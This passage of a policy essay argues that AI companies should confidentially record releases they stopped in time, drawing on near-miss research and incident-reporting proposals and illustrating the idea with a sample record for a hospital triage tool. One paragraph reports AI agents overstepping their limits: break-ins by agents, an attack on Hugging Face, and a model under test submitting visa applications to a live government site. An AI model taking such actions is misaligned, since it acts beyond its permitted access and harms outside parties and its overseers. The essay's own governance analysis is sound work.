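Reading about an accident that almost happened can make people less careful, contrary to what these schemes assume. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants controlled a simulated Mars rover. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and that driving through one carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of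 the others.

Both groups had the same risk figures, so the rover's earlier luck was no good reason for them to behave differently. The near misses seem to have made the same risk feel smaller. But people playing a game have less to lose than a company does, and these players had no colleague arguing for caution.

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the same problem in real companies. They used American airline data from 1990 to 2007 and a statistical model that compared each airline with itself over time, so that permanent differences between airlines would not distort the result. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of it. The study was observational, so other changes at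 the same time could explain part of the pattern.

How a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it looked like a disaster they had escaped.

An averted deployment is slightly different because someone prevented the harm on purpose. Nobody seems to have tested whether reading about such cases makes managers more careful or more complacent. Until someone does, an entry that says only "launch postponed, no patients harmed" is risky, since a reader could take it as proof that there was nothing to worry about. The entry should describe the harm the objector expected and how it would have happened.

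### What the proposals for AI would record

Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed in 2023 that AI companies report near misses under a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme modelled on aviation's. He objects to relying on media reports because these usually come after the harm, and he wants companies to learn how others prevented serious incidents. A broad reading of his proposal would include a release that someone stopped in time. But if the scheme copied aviation's focus on events, it would exclude the triage tool because the tool never came near a patient.

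*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices that the designers of any scheme have to make. It defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have, and describes two earlier stages, a hazard (a dangerous condition within the system) and a situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world). The triage tool's blind spot for women with chest pain was a hazard. A scheme that accepted reports of hazards could therefore record the flaw, but none of the seven choices covers the company's decision to stop.

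Their framework can still help in designing a scheme that does. The last column below applies it to stopped releases.

| Choice | Wei and Heim's options | What would suit stopped releases |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees or governments | The company reports, and staff can add their own account; a body with no power to punish receives the reason |
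| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, since an objection to a biased hiring tool concerns rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Hazard, with a new category for the decision to stop |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for the plan and its outcome; voluntary for staff accounts |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
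| What happens afterwards | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Yearly totals, and audits of a sample |

Wei and Heim warn that reporting schemes rarely achieve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer information. This is a good reason to split the record, so that a regulator could learn that a planned release did not happen and a separate body could learn why. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. It argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

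CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists could report what they saw. An independent agency would investigate significant cases. Mandatory reporting would capture a stopped deployment only if the law listed stops as reportable incidents, and members of the public can't report a product they have never heard of. Voluntary reporting is more promising, but CSET found that in healthcare it missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

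*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) reports that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, whereas AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. It leaves open whether unrealised harm should count as an incident. Its monitoring guidelines begin after deployment, so the triage tool would fall outside them. It does recommend preserving records of approvals and of how staff escalated concerns, which a researcher studying stopped deployments would need, but only to explain incidents in systems already in use.

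Sidhu and colleagues also compared the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only four explicitly described a channel for escalation or whistleblowing. The others may have internal channels, but a scheme that depends on staff reports would need to cover those companies too.

Since the summer's break-ins by AI agents, governments have moved quickly towards more reporting of incidents, rather than of stopped deployments. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Australia is considering a reporting duty with deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Fischer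 and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that for now companies decide how, when and what to report.

Existing reporting thresholds can be high. California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Lowering the threshold would help, but incident reports would still omit decisions that prevented an incident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries using criteria that include whether their reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks. A country could meet that criterion without recording any cancelled releases.

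### A minimal record

A scheme that passed the test would combine the trial registry's early registration with aviation's confidentiality. The company would register the plan when it set a release date. If the date passed without the planned release, the company would have to report the outcome to the regulator and the reason to the separate body. A year later, it would add what had happened since.

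The example below uses the triage tool, with invented details. It follows two of Sidhu and colleagues' suggestions for incident reports by marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and linking later updates to the first report.

| Field | Entry | How certain | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release | 4 March 2025, to 14 hospitals; registered on 13 January | Known | Regulator and separate body |
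| Objection | 10 February: a clinical adviser warned that the tool underrates chest pain in women, so nurses might make a patient with a heart attack wait | Known | Separate body |
| Who decided, and what | 12 February: the product manager postponed the release to July | Known | Regulator sees only the new date |
| Reason: danger to patients | Yes | Known | Separate body |
| Reason: four-month repair | Yes | Known | Separate body |
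| Reason: a customer wanted another product | Unclear whether this affected the decision | Unknown | Separate body |
| Would it have gone ahead in March without any objection? | Probably; the project file shows no other obstacle | Estimated | Separate body |
| What happened next (added February 2026) | Released on 7 July 2025. In a test on the past records of 200 women with heart attacks, the old version gave 30 of them low priority and the repaired version 8 | Known | Separate body; the regulator sees the release date |

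The adviser is listed in the record as "a clinical adviser" because the panel may have had only one nurse, whom the word "nurse" could identify. Each of the three reasons has its own question, so the company can't mention the repair and leave out the danger. The hardest question to answer honestly is what would have happened without an objection, but the manager can answer it far better within a month than in an interview five years later.

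The final field helps readers judge whether the stop prevented harm. The old version would have given low priority to 15% of the women in the test, which suggests that the warning was sound. The test does not show how many patients would have died, because a nurse might have overruled the tool.

An entry this short would take perhaps an hour to write. Researchers could use it to work out which emails or test reports to ask for, though it would not replace them.

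### Objections to such a record

Staff may write less down if they know that an objection leads to a report. There is good evidence for part of this concern. Wei and Heim cite studies in which fear of identification was a main reason for not reporting, and the fear persisted even in anonymous systems. The studies do not show that engineers would also write fewer memos, and nobody appears to have measured that for a scheme like this one.

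Supporters can reply that people do report when they trust the protection. The FAA says that NASA has never breached the confidentiality of an ASRS report, and the number of reports has grown a great deal, although some of that growth may come from airlines forwarding reports from their internal systems. But the same model failed on the railways. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined NASA's confidential scheme for railway workers. They doubt that AI developers would be keener to join, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

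Confidentiality is also harder to provide for AI. A pilot's report is one of about 12,000 in a month, whereas a leading AI company may cancel one flagship model in a year. People in the industry would recognize the company even with its name removed, so the separate body might have to publish only totals for many companies. A legislature would also have to keep the records out of lawsuits, because a promise like the FAA's binds only the agency that makes it. The law could protect the record itself but not the emails and test results behind it, so that it wouldn't hide misconduct.

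Another objection is that companies will report stops to get credit for them. A company could announce an ambitious product, cancel it and claim to have protected the public. Registering the plan first makes this harder, and some evidence from medicine suggests that early registration reduces flattering reports. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, when researchers had to register their main measure of success in advance. Other things changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

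Early registration doesn't stop a company from registering a release it never intended to make. The separate body could check a sample of entries for signs of a real plan, such as a budget or a date promised to customers. Keeping individual records confidential would remove some of the temptation to register such releases, though the company could still issue its own press release.

Companies may be more likely to avoid the scheme than to exploit it. If the duty to report begins when a company sets a release date, managers can avoid it by not setting one. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers used vague rules about safety defects to deny that they had anything to hand over. They also cite a study of American data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies in those states did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. The duty should therefore begin with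 something a company can't easily do without, such as final safety testing or the first date it gives a customer.

The remaining objection is that the details could help people misuse AI, and that a stolen database of these records would be valuable. Wei and Heim agree that sharing security weaknesses carries risks, but say that sharing safety hazards is essential for learning. Leaving out the method and waiting until developers have fixed the flaw would suit these records as well as a company's public explanations, but there is little direct evidence of how well these precautions would work for AI models. Aviation's experience is of limited help, because a report about a confusing runway sign is of little use to an attacker.
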